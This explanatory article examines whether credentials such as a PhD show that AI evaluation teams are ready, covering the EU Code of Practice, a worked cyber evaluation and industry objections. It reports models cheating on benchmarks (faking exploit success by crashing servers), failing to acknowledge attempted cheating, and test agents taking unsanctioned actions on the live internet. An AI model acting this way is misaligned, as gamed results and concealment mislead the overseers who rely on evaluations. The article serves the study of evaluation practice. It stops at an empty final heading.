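# Qualification requirements for AI model evaluation teams: do degrees show that assessors are ready?

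## What does a model evaluation team do, and what would make it ready?

A model evaluation is a structured test of an AI model. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, such as break into a computer network. A safety evaluation measures what the model tends to do, and whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. Assessors are the people who design, run or interpret these tests. Rule-makers have begun to set out who is qualified for this work. In the EU, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025, "the Code") has a chapter on safety and security that lists a PhD among its indicative qualifications. Whether a degree is good evidence that an assessor is ready depends on what the work involves.

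Companies test models before release because the results can change what they release, and to whom. Several have published frontier AI safety frameworks, policies that name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without extra safeguards, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its members' practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Assessors test whether a new model has any of the listed capabilities, and the company then decides on safeguards or further development. Because of the large increase in Claude Mythos Preview's capabilities, Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to make the model generally available and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

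An internal evaluation team works for the provider, the company that built the model. The provider has a product to release, which is one reason the Frontier Model Forum favours separating assessment staff from development staff. An external evaluator, as the Code defines independence, does not depend on the provider for finance, operations or management, and reaches its conclusions free of the provider's control. In practice, independence can be less clear-cut. When METR, a research non-profit, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR (2026) changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warned readers against treating the exercise as robust formal oversight.

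### One cyber evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could carry out a cyberattack on its own. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published enough about its cyber tests to show how such an evaluation runs. AISI is an external evaluator, but an internal team has to go through the same stages.

The team can damage the evaluation's validity, which is how far the result supports the conclusion drawn from it, at any stage. Under the Code, a rigorous evaluation has internal validity (the result is accurate for the test setting), external validity (the result is a fair proxy for the model's behaviour outside that setting) and reproducibility (other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions). "Internal" refers to the test setting, not to internal teams.

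The team first defines the threat, meaning who attacks what, with which skills and resources, and how the model helps. A novice who asks a chatbot for advice calls for a different test than a criminal group that points an autonomous agent at a company network. Someone on the team therefore has to know how real intrusions unfold. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes matching the prompts to the attacker, so that a test about inexperienced users contains the kind of questions they ask. It also reports that performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a team that tests only web break-ins can't conclude that the model is harmless.

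Tasks come in two main formats. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find a secret string, the flag, inside a target system. These challenges are easy to score, but each tests a narrow skill. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, where an attack takes many linked steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. The same model can perform very differently on the two formats. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level flag challenges but finished the range in only 3 of 10 attempts, completing an average of 22 steps per attempt.

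Choosing tasks is partly an examiner's skill, since the designer has to know what each task really demands. Mythos Preview also failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which AISI built around the computers that run industrial equipment. A careless reader would have concluded that the model could not attack industrial systems. AISI drew no such conclusion, because the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. A newer version of the same model later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

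Building the test environment is a job for systems and security engineers. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built an open set of targets with 15 real web applications and 8 company-like networks containing 156 internal machines. Their software deploys each target in isolation, resets it between runs and checks any reported success against evidence from the running system. If the engineers forget the reset, a second attempt may start with access that the first attempt gained, which would make the success rate too high. Setup errors can just as easily make the rate too low. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cyber task that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve by misconfiguring it. In a table of pass rates, failure on that task would look like a lack of ability.

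Elicitation means getting the model to show its full ability. Assessors rewrite prompts, adjust settings, train the model further on similar tasks, bypass its safeguards and build scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work in a loop. They also decide how much computing the model may use, which they usually count in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Under the Code, elicitation must at least match what the relevant misuse actors could manage.

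The computing budget alone can determine an evaluation's result. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a team that stopped every run at 20 million would have reported that no model could take over the network. AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it has an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for one recent model from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

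Assessors can also overestimate a model's capability by tuning their prompts on the same tasks that they later score, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks apart. Hints in the prompt can raise scores too. GPT-5.5, the strongest system that Liu and colleagues tested, solved 31.7% of the tasks that start from a foothold inside a network, and 46.3% when the prompt contained more concrete hints. Both figures are valid, but they measure performance under different conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluation, argues more generally that a capability claim without its elicitation set-up is only a claim about a testing configuration. Good elicitation takes practical familiarity with current models and tools, which probably goes out of date faster than any other skill on the team.

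Scoring is nearly mechanical when the task is to find a flag. For more complex tasks, someone has to turn an intention into a rule that software can apply. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran a benchmark in which a model must exploit a known software vulnerability, and the scoring program checks the target server for a particular effect. CAISI says some models produced the effect without exploiting the vulnerability. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that in at least 4.8% of the logs from that benchmark, the model scored a success by bringing the server down with a flood of traffic. The cheating rates on two other benchmarks were well below 1%.

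The way assessors score cheating can affect a result more than anything else. METR estimated the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement, and an assessor who published only one of them would have misled readers.

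The team needs someone who is comfortable with small-sample statistics. If AISI's ten attempts on The Last Ones were independent, three successes are compatible with a true success rate from roughly 11% to 60% (a 95% Wilson interval). The team also has to choose a summary figure that fits the threat. An attacker who can try ten times without detection needs only one success, and at a true rate of 30% the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 97%. The chance of five successes out of five is 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.2%, and reporting that figure for this attacker would greatly understate the danger.

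Long tasks make this harder because there are so few of them. AISI's longer time-horizon estimates rest on six tasks of eight hours or more, and only a few human experts have timed themselves on them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test set can show that the model's horizon is long but not where it ends. Reporting a single confident number of hours would hide this limit.

Then someone has to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model wrote and did. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examined 6,390 attempts at 71 flag challenges by agents based on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several gave up readily on hard tasks. Two made tool calls in fewer than half their turns, although the instructions required one in every turn. All of this lowers the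 pass rate, and an assessor who looked only at pass rates would attribute the low scores to weak hacking skills.

Reading logs can also expose faults in the tasks. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the logs of a customer-service benchmark and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. When they removed those tasks, the average rate of success on all five tries at a task rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

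Whoever reads the transcripts needs enough domain knowledge to recognise a shortcut and enough methodological skill to classify thousands of attempts consistently. Kirgis and colleagues recommend writing a rubric and checking its labels against human judgement on transcripts that were not used to draft it. This is difficult because there is so much to read. In *Transect*, Pilditch and Voudouris (2026) worked on a single evaluation that generated almost 13 million tokens, far more than a person can read closely. Language models can help with the reading, but they warn that this leaves assessors a great deal of analytical freedom, so two teams may reach different findings from the same record. Asking the tested model what it did is no substitute, because models in AISI's experiments did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating.

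The team's last task is to write the conclusion that the people deciding on release will use. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone had given it network access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Writing that the model can take over corporate networks, or that it is no threat to a competent company, would have gone beyond the evidence.

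This stage takes judgement about threats as well as plain writing. METR had no reliable number, so it relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and it told readers so. The company has more to consider in its own decision, because a model's cyber skills also help defenders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) has firms weigh those benefits too.

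### Credential, competence and readiness

A credential is a record of a past achievement, such as a degree, a publication or years in a job. Competence is the ability to do a stated task to a stated standard. For example, someone with a 2019 doctorate in network security is competent at building cyber ranges if they can deliver one that resets fully between runs and that a skilled human can solve. Someone who left school at sixteen may also be competent at this.

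Readiness is narrower than competence because it means being competent to run a particular evaluation now, with the model and tools in use. An engineer whose ranges worked well for runs of 2 million tokens may be unready to test a model that runs for 100 million, if the logging software fails long before the end. The same engineer may be ready a month later, after fixing the software.

A verifiable standard is a written requirement that any outsider can check and get the same result. An example is "Given these 40 transcripts, 10 of which contain cheating, the team shall find at least 9 of the 10 and raise no more than 2 false alarms." A test like this, on cases whose right answers the organiser already knows, is called a proficiency test. "Assessors shall have suitable experience" is not verifiable, because two inspectors can disagree about what is suitable. A verifiable requirement can still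 be irrelevant. Any inspector can confirm that an assessor holds a PhD, but this shows only that the assessor has the credential.

Certification attests that a person is competent. For example, an examining body might set a practical exam for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, and certify those who pass. Accreditation attests that an organisation is competent to test or to certify. An accreditation body might inspect a testing laboratory or the examining body. AISI used "certification" in another sense when it judged the science too young for evaluations to certify that an AI system is safe. That judgement leaves open whether anyone could certify people for particular tasks. It should be possible to establish that an assessor reads transcripts accurately even while nobody can guarantee that a model is harmless.

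A team can stop being ready without anyone losing a skill, because the models it tests change. After agents under test took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in July 2026, staff wrote in AISI's *Incident Report* that they had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. Even a new version of the same model can make an earlier judgement outdated. The newer Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for its predecessor. A check on an assessor's readiness therefore needs a date and a named task, and its result becomes outdated as models change.

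A team can also be ready when no member has every skill. The Code requires the team as a whole to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. For example, a former penetration tester, an infrastructure engineer, a specialist in elicitation and a statistician could run the cyber evaluation together, though none could run it alone, provided that they know enough about one another's work. The tester has to explain that a crashed server is not a successful exploit before the engineer writes the scoring rule. If a tenth of the attempts were refusals, whoever reads the transcripts has to tell the statistician. Four people with stronger individual records would still be unready if none of them had worked with the current model's tools, or if none had time to read the transcripts.

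## What do the rules ask of an internal evaluation team?

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate any general-purpose model that carries systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes this risk once a model's training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act is vague about how companies should meet their duties. The Code fills in the processes, and the Code, not the Act, sets the requirements for the people who run the tests. Independent experts wrote the Code in several drafts, working with around 1,000 stakeholders, and the staff requirement changed between drafts.

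### How a PhD came into the text

Under Measure 10.9 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, evaluation teams were to have the "necessary qualifications for their work", meaning competence in machine learning and access to people who understand the risk. The measure specified no credential, and the domain expertise could come from outside the team. For example, three machine-learning engineers who could consult a virologist might have met it.

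Measure 10.9 would have been hard to check because it had no target or other verifiable standard. Several other measures in the same draft had numerical targets. For the most severe risks, for example, a company would aim to put 75% as many engineering hours into elicitation as into its largest project outside safety. The drafters also wanted measures to be specific and to avoid unnecessary proxies. For staff, those aims conflict, because the easy things to inspect, such as degrees, are proxies for competence.

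The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, and stakeholders had until 30 March to comment (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). Its Measure II.4.11 introduced particular credentials, with a PhD as an example. The same draft dropped the stand-alone numerical performance indicators, according to the trade association techUK (2025). An industry submission, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, proposed removing the credentials for internal teams until verifiable standards exist. The drafters kept them in the final Code of 10 July 2025, which lists a PhD as one of several alternatives.

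### What the final wording requires

Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* opens with the company's duty to have teams that combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk. A list of "indicative qualifications" follows, which comes down to three criteria:

- Research: a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or research or engineering experience of equivalent weight, so long as it is relevant to the systemic risk.
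- Method: a part in designing or developing an evaluation method for that risk. The method must be published, and either peer-reviewed or in wide use.
- Work: three years in a directly relevant field. If the field is a new one, time spent studying it, or working in a field whose knowledge carries over, can count instead.

The company is responsible for ensuring that the team as a whole is qualified. The appendix doesn't require any particular member to meet a criterion or specify how many members should. A team of ten could comply with two qualified people if, between them, they had expertise in both the technical work and the risk. A team of five virologists with doctorates would fail, even though each met the research criterion, because none of them would have the technical expertise.

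"Indicative" means that the qualifications are signs of expertise. A team with none of them may comply if the company can show the team's expertise in some other way, and a team with all of them may still fall short. Other provisions use firmer language. Measure 8.1, on who in the company is responsible for risk, is "presumed to be fulfilled" when the company takes certain listed steps, and Appendix 3.5 sets out what adequate qualification "requires" of an external evaluator. Appendix 3.4 uses neither phrase about internal teams.

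Meeting any one of the criteria is enough, because they are joined by "or". Even the research criterion doesn't require a doctorate, since publications or equivalent experience also satisfy it.

"Equivalent" is the least precise word in the list. The Code doesn't specify how much engineering work is equivalent to a doctorate, so one company might accept two years of building evaluation software and another might require six. The word leaves less room for interpretation in the work criterion, because a substitute for the three years is allowed only where the field is nascent. That probably includes research on how humans might lose control of AI models, but it clearly excludes virology.

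The words "and/or" are also hard to apply, because a qualification may be evidence of technical expertise, domain knowledge or both, and the company has to work out which. The research criterion also requires relevance to the systemic risk. A doctorate in virology is plainly relevant to biological weapons, but a doctorate in machine learning is relevant only if the criterion is read broadly. On a narrow reading, the research criterion could seldom be evidence of technical expertise for a biological evaluation, though "and/or" assumes that it can be. The broad reading therefore seems better, even though it lets in almost any machine-learning doctorate. The Code says to interpret its terms by their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk, but this doesn't settle the question, because one can argue that the purpose calls for people who understand models or for people who understand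 this particular danger.

An engineer who built a company's confidential tests for bioweapons knowledge doesn't meet the method criterion, however good the tests are, because the company never published them. The company may have had good reason, since someone with bad intentions could use published tests as training material. The engineer would have to rely on "equivalent" experience instead.

These requirements apply only to the full risk assessment, which a company carries out before it puts a model on the market and again after certain later changes. In between, companies run lighter, often automated evaluations at set points, such as stages of training. Measure 1.2 exempts these evaluations from all of Appendix 3, so a team with no relevant expertise could run them without breaching Appendix 3.4. Companies use the results to help decide whether to begin a full assessment early.

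### Four people and three criteria

Suppose a company needs one team to test whether its model can help with biological weapons and another to test its cyberattack skills. Four people apply. One is a 24-year-old engineer with one year of work experience who wrote a published cyber evaluation that many companies now use. Another is a machine-learning researcher who has just finished a doctorate on speech recognition.

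| Applicant | Team | Research criterion | Method criterion | Work criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist with a new PhD who has never tested a model | Biological | Yes | No | Perhaps, if the doctorate was a paid job |
| Penetration tester with ten years' work and no degree | Cyber | Probably, through equivalent experience | No | Yes |
| Young engineer who wrote a widely used evaluation | Cyber | Perhaps, through equivalent experience | Yes | Only if the field counts as nascent |
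| Machine-learning PhD from an unrelated specialty | Either | Yes on a broad reading of "relevant", no on a narrow one | No | Probably not |

The virologist has the clearest claim to qualify under the research criterion but is far from ready. Whether the machine-learning researcher qualifies depends entirely on the meaning of "relevant", which is unsettled. The researcher's claim would be stronger if the company were testing for loss of control, because understanding that risk includes understanding how models learn.

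On the broad reading, the company complies if it puts the virologist and the machine-learning researcher on the biological team. The virologist has domain knowledge, the researcher has technical expertise, and both have doctorates. But neither has tested a model for a dangerous capability. They might set the computing budget for every run too low for the model, or mistake its refusals for ignorance, and the company could not foresee these mistakes from the list of qualifications.

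Neither the penetration tester nor the engineer has a doctorate, but together they make an equally good case for the cyber team. They also seem more likely to run a sound test, because the tester knows how real intrusions unfold and the engineer has already built an evaluation that outsiders rely on. Still, nobody could tell from the list whether the engineer has worked with the current model's tools.

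None of the criteria has a time limit, so a doctorate from 1995 counts as much as one from last month, and an evaluation method still counts even if every current model solves its tasks. The criteria don't cover whether someone can get full performance out of a new model, build a target that resets properly between runs, interpret three successes in ten attempts or spot cheating in a transcript. Only the method criterion involves evaluation, and someone can design good test questions without being good at running long tests of agents. Appendix 3.4 also doesn't set how much someone has to contribute to count as part of the team, so a famous biologist who attends one meeting might be listed as a member.

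Other parts of Appendix 3 cover the quality of the work. Efforts to elicit a model's capabilities, for instance, must be at least state of the art, so a company that falls short has broken its commitment even if its team is well qualified. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can also check the work as well as the team's qualifications, because the company must send it at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks.

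Five samples are very few, however. If 4.8% of logs contain false successes, as in the CAISI benchmark, the chance that five random logs include at least one is about 22% (1 − 0.952<sup>5</sup>). If a run looks suspicious, the office would have to request many more logs and would need people who can read them.

The second half of Appendix 3.4 covers what the company gives its team, which matters to readiness at least as much as qualifications do. Assessors should get adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, along with relevant training data and past results. They also need enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineers who can find the software bugs and refusals that lower scores. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable amount of time for most risks and methods. This figure is also only an example, but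 an outsider with access to the company's records could check it by counting days.

### External evaluators face a different test

Under Appendix 3.5, the company must normally also bring in independent external evaluators. These evaluators must have significant domain expertise and be "technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations". They must also have information security procedures in place and agree to protect commercial secrets if they need access to any. The appendix does not list a degree, publications or a minimum number of years of experience.

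By this test the virologist and the machine-learning researcher would fail, since neither has experience of conducting model evaluations. Oddly, they can form an adequate team as employees on the broad reading, but if they resigned and set up a consultancy, the same company could not count them as adequately qualified to do the same job. The Code's requirements for external evaluators directly concern the task, while those for internal teams mostly concern members' backgrounds.

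The contrast is only partial, because external evaluators also work under Appendix 3 as a whole, so a company may well use the list in Appendix 3.4 as a guide when it chooses them. "Significant" and "experienced" are no easier to measure than "equivalent". The company may also rely on an external evaluator's own assurance that it has enough staff.

A company may also go ahead without external testing if it starts its search for evaluators early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone adequately qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Another exception covers models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. Appendix 3.4 has no exception for a company that can't find qualified people for its internal team.

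### What companies have to disclose about their teams

Before putting a model on the market, a company that has signed the Code must normally give the AI Office a Model Report on the risks it found and how it assessed them. If external evaluators took part, the company must use the qualification criteria to explain in the report why it chose them. For internal teams, the company must describe their access to the model and their other resources, but it doesn't have to describe their qualifications.

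The AI Office can still ask companies to show that they have followed the Code, and under Measure 10.1 they keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk assessment so that they can do so. The public is likely to learn less, because companies publish summaries of their Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summaries cover results and safeguards at a high level. A company can meet its publication duties without revealing who ran its tests or what experience they had.

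Companies that sign the Code must also adopt a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how they manage these risks, and they could describe their teams there. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model text written as if by an imaginary developer. The developer promises that each evaluation team "will include members with at least one" of three qualifications, which closely follow the Code's list.

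The Code's qualifications are only indicative, but METR's wording commits the developer to having them on every team. It also treats a doctorate, like publications and equivalent contributions, as evidence of research or engineering experience rather than as a qualification in its own right. A company that copied this sentence would take on a firmer duty than the Code imposes, although "members" doesn't specify how many people must be qualified. The virologist and the machine-learning researcher could still make up the biological team, since neither the template nor the Code requires anyone to have tested a model.

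METR does not offer the template as a recommendation. In the November 2025 version, METR wrote that it did not believe the template was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. That version still has a section on qualified evaluation teams.

Whether a framework has to mention staff is debatable. The Code requires a high-level description of the company's processes and measures for assessing and mitigating risk. METR interprets this as including how the company will comply with the Code's commitments on risk assessment, which incorporate Appendix 3 and its rules on teams. A company could reply that a "high-level" description doesn't have to cover staff qualifications. On that view, it could leave out who does the testing and still consider its framework in line with the Code.

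### Legal force and enforcement

No company has to sign the Code. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can show that they comply with the AI Act by other appropriate methods. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But Torraco, in *Taming systemic risk*, describes it as carrying "quasi-binding force", since it offers a recognised route to compliance and some legal certainty. A company that uses another method has to persuade the AI Office that it is good enough.

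Signatories also have some flexibility. One of the Code's recitals, the statements of principle at its beginning, treats other, more efficient ways of demonstrating equal or better safety as advances that deserve wider adoption. A company might argue that a practical test of its assessors is one of these advances. The argument looks reasonable for Appendix 3.4 in particular, where the qualifications are only indicative, but the Code doesn't guarantee that the AI Office will accept it.

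The rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model or have one recalled. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Commission seems unlikely to act against a company merely because its assessors lack doctorates, since the Code makes doctorates optional. A dispute about staff would more likely start from a doubtful result. If a company reported that its model could not help with a cyberattack and outsiders quickly showed that it could, the AI Office might ask who had run the tests and with what expertise. The company would then find it awkward to defend a team that met none of the criteria. Having several doctorates on the team would make it easier to defend,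 but the failed evaluation would still be a problem under the rules on rigour and elicitation.

### The United States asks for less

American rules put more weight on what a company documents than on whom it employs. In 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published the federal AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary. Organisations that follow it define, assess and document how they make sure that operators and practitioners are proficient. This approach is closer to the EU's second draft than to its final text, because it concerns ability and names no degree. Each organisation decides what proficient means.

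Neither New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature passed in 2025, nor California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the people who test models to have a degree or a set length of experience. The RAISE Act relies on a large developer's written safety protocol. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and one clause, which METR quotes, requires them to describe how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a standards body agreed on what an AI evaluator must be able to do, large developers in California would have to explain how they approach that standard, without any change to the law.

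## Should a rule name a PhD?

The Code's drafters compromised by including a PhD as one option on an indicative list. A stricter rule would require a doctorate, and a looser one would require only a competent team. None of the companies and organisations discussed below asked for a compulsory doctorate, so the practical disagreement is over whether a rule should list credentials at all.

### The case for naming credentials

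Model evaluation is empirical research, and a doctorate in an empirical subject trains people to do research. AISI has called evaluation "a new and rapidly evolving science" and appointed researchers to lead its own team. The Code's glossary supports this view, suggesting that a company can show internal validity through large enough samples, tests of statistical power, control of confounding variables, separation of training data from test data, and blind labelling. After four years, a doctoral student in an empirical subject has probably dealt with most of these, while a software developer may have dealt with few of them.

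But doctorates teach these habits only in some disciplines. A person can earn a doctorate in theoretical computer science without running an experiment, while a hospital statistician with a master's degree may calculate statistical power every week. An inspector can also check the company's records for blind labelling without knowing who holds which degree. And many faults in a cyber evaluation are engineering faults, such as a misconfigured target or a token budget that is too small. The argument shows that a team needs research skill, but not that a doctorate is good evidence of it.

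Assessing some risks also requires deep knowledge of a subject. The METR template notes that making a chemical or biological weapon typically takes specialised knowledge and tacit skills, which people learn more from lab work than from papers. An assessor without them can't easily tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work or only sounds fluent. In virology, a doctorate is a normal way to get this knowledge.

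For other risks, a degree is a weaker sign of knowledge. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Many people learn to break into networks on the job. Research on loss of control is so new that few people can hold a doctorate in it. For manipulation, ten years of running political campaigns might prepare an assessor as well as a thesis in psychology. Even in biology, a laboratory technician may have more of the tacit skill than a professor who has not done lab work in years.

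A doctorate also covers a narrow field. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote that there are no "one stop shops" among external assessors, and that having different experts assess different things is more realistic. He was writing about whole organisations, and the point is stronger for one person with one degree.

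Another argument for credentials is that a regulator with few staff can check them quickly. It can confirm a degree by emailing a university, whereas an expert might need several days to find out whether someone can elicit a model's full ability. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code published a statement with the final text in July 2025, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces. They praised the AI Office's employees but said that they were few and constantly faced urgent deadlines. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that experts would go to bodies like AISI unless the Commission changed how it recruits.

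The value of a quick check of credentials depends on the number of teams. The chairs drafted the Code assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these rules. If each provider had one team for each of the four named risks, the AI Office would have 20 to 60 teams to consider, few enough to examine more closely than by reading CVs. The case for a quick check would be stronger if the number of providers grew, and the chairs expected hundreds of models to pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. Even then, the office could use credentials to decide which teams to examine first and spend its experts' time on those.

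Supporters of a named list can also argue that, without one, a company in a hurry to release a model could give the evaluation to whoever was free. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, note that assessors have great discretion over how they test these models, which gives a company ways to bias the outcome. They compare purely internal testing to writing your own exam and then grading it. They recommend bringing in outsiders, but the same worry supports a minimum standard for a company's own assessors.

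Credentials are a weak remedy for this, however. Employees with doctorates have the same employer and incentives as those without. Thin staffing is also partly a shortage of hours, which qualification requirements don't address. The second draft's 75% target for elicitation work addressed hours directly, but Brundage objected that a company's largest project outside safety may occupy hundreds of people, so a company would have to nearly double its engineering staff or drastically cut its other work. The third draft's credential requirements would burden a large company far less. They can prevent the worst case, a team in which nobody has done research or worked in the field.

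The remaining argument is about legal certainty. A company that must field a team with "technical expertise" can't be sure the AI Office will agree that its team qualifies, but a company given a list of qualifications can hire to match it. Certainty is much of what the Code offers. CSET expects signatories to have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways, and ALLAI, in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), expects them to face fewer audits. Euronews (2025) quoted a policy manager at the technology lobby group CCIA, who complained that the third draft still didn't give companies the legal certainty they needed.

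The Code's list gives a company less certainty than it might hope, because a team can match the list and still lack the expertise the rule is meant to ensure. Making the list compulsory would provide that certainty but exclude some capable people, so drafters have to give up either some certainty for the company or some openness to unusual candidates. The public benefits from the certainty only if people who match the list run better evaluations.

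### Microsoft's objection

The industry submission that asked the drafters to remove the credentials came from Microsoft. The German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister) lists it as document SG2504080025 under Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, in the entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026). Microsoft sent it to the federal economics ministry on 8 April 2025, nine days after the drafters' deadline for written comments. The ministry was still worth persuading because member states sit on the AI Board, which had to assess whether the Code was adequate. Microsoft had a direct interest in the rule because it might have to staff its own teams under it.

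In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft argues that qualifications such as a PhD reflect "a particular assessor profile". It says this profile is not backed by a standard for measuring whether an assessor is ready, or by any other evidence that the qualification makes a difference. If so, the drafters had no grounds for thinking that a team with a PhD holder would test a model better than a team without one.

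The lack of an accepted test of readiness is a real problem, but it affects every way of choosing assessors, including Microsoft's own. A company without such a test still has to hire people, and presumably it reads their CVs. To show that a list of credentials is worse than no list, Microsoft would need evidence that teams with the credentials do no better, and it offered none. It could fairly answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever writes the rule. The drafters themselves said that measures had to be suitable and necessary for their purpose, and showing that a criterion is suitable requires some evidence that it works.

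Microsoft also notes that in large companies, research teams may devise evaluations that security or other engineering teams then run. Suppose three researchers write 40 cyber tasks and pass them to a security group of twelve people, none of whom has a doctorate. A rule written for researchers fits the three who wrote the tasks but is little help in judging the twelve who deploy the targets, watch the runs and repair the logging.

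Under the final Code, the company could count all fifteen as one team, and the engineers' experience would qualify on its own. The division of labour supports setting different criteria for different jobs more than it supports having no criteria. It also creates a risk that checking both groups' qualifications would not reveal. The engineers may know that a target failed to reset between runs but not realise that this spoils the result, and the researchers, who would realise it, may never hear about the failure.

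Microsoft also fears that naming one profile will narrow the field. If a rule defines the norm before anyone has evidence about what matters, companies may overlook good assessors who don't fit it. A list with alternatives formally keeps the field open, but a cautious legal department is likely to prefer a candidate whose doctorate needs no explanation over one whose "equivalent experience" has to be justified in a memo. METR's template, which includes a promise about every team, shows how a flexible criterion could become a fixed requirement in this way, although nobody has to adopt the template.

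Microsoft therefore concludes that the criteria should stay optional until someone develops verifiable standards. This proposal is weak because it sets no date and assigns nobody to write the standards. A legal commentary in Verfassungsblog (2025), published the day Microsoft sent its submission, described the international and European standards bodies' discussions on general-purpose models as still early and mostly informal. According to the third draft's preamble, the Code may serve as a bridge until a harmonised standard exists. If the Code was meant for the period without a standard, the lack of one is a poor reason to leave out its staffing criteria.

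### The drafters' principle on proxies

The best support for Microsoft's case comes from the code's drafters. In the opening pages of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs repeated their aim of "avoiding unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics". They said the purpose was to make measures robust against misspecification and attempts at circumvention.

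A proxy invites circumvention because a company can improve the proxy without improving what it stands for. If a rule requires a doctorate, the company can simply add someone with the right degree to the team list and keep running its tests as before. Yet the draft that states this principle also introduced the credentials, which seems inconsistent.

The defence of naming a PhD depends on the word "unnecessary" in the principle against unnecessary proxies. A drafter needs a proxy when the thing itself cannot be measured, and Microsoft's central claim is that nobody can yet measure readiness. If that is right, any staffing requirement that an outsider can check will be a proxy. Accepting Microsoft's claim therefore makes it harder to call a proxy unnecessary, and so harder to apply the principle.

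Experience of running model evaluations is also a proxy, since people can do a job badly for years, but it is much closer to the task than a thesis is. The drafters knew this, because they asked external evaluators for that experience in the final Code. So the principle allows some list of credentials but counts against requiring a doctorate wherever experience of the task would serve. The drafters could reply that few people had this experience in 2025, and that strictly requiring it would have made some teams impossible to staff. Microsoft described expert external assessors as few in its submission, which gives that reply some support.

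Proxies also go out of date, as the chairs had seen with the Act's computing threshold, which uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy for a model's capabilities. The chairs thought the threshold might have been sensible when the Act passed and it applied to a handful of models, but by July 2025 they were urging the Commission to update it and to explore thresholds based on capability. A list of credentials can go out of date in the same way. The chairs suggested reviewing the Code about every two years, which is a long time for any criterion that depends on what current models can do. Brundage had asked for quarterly updates, with a quarter's grace for companies to catch up.

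### How much of the objection survives the final text

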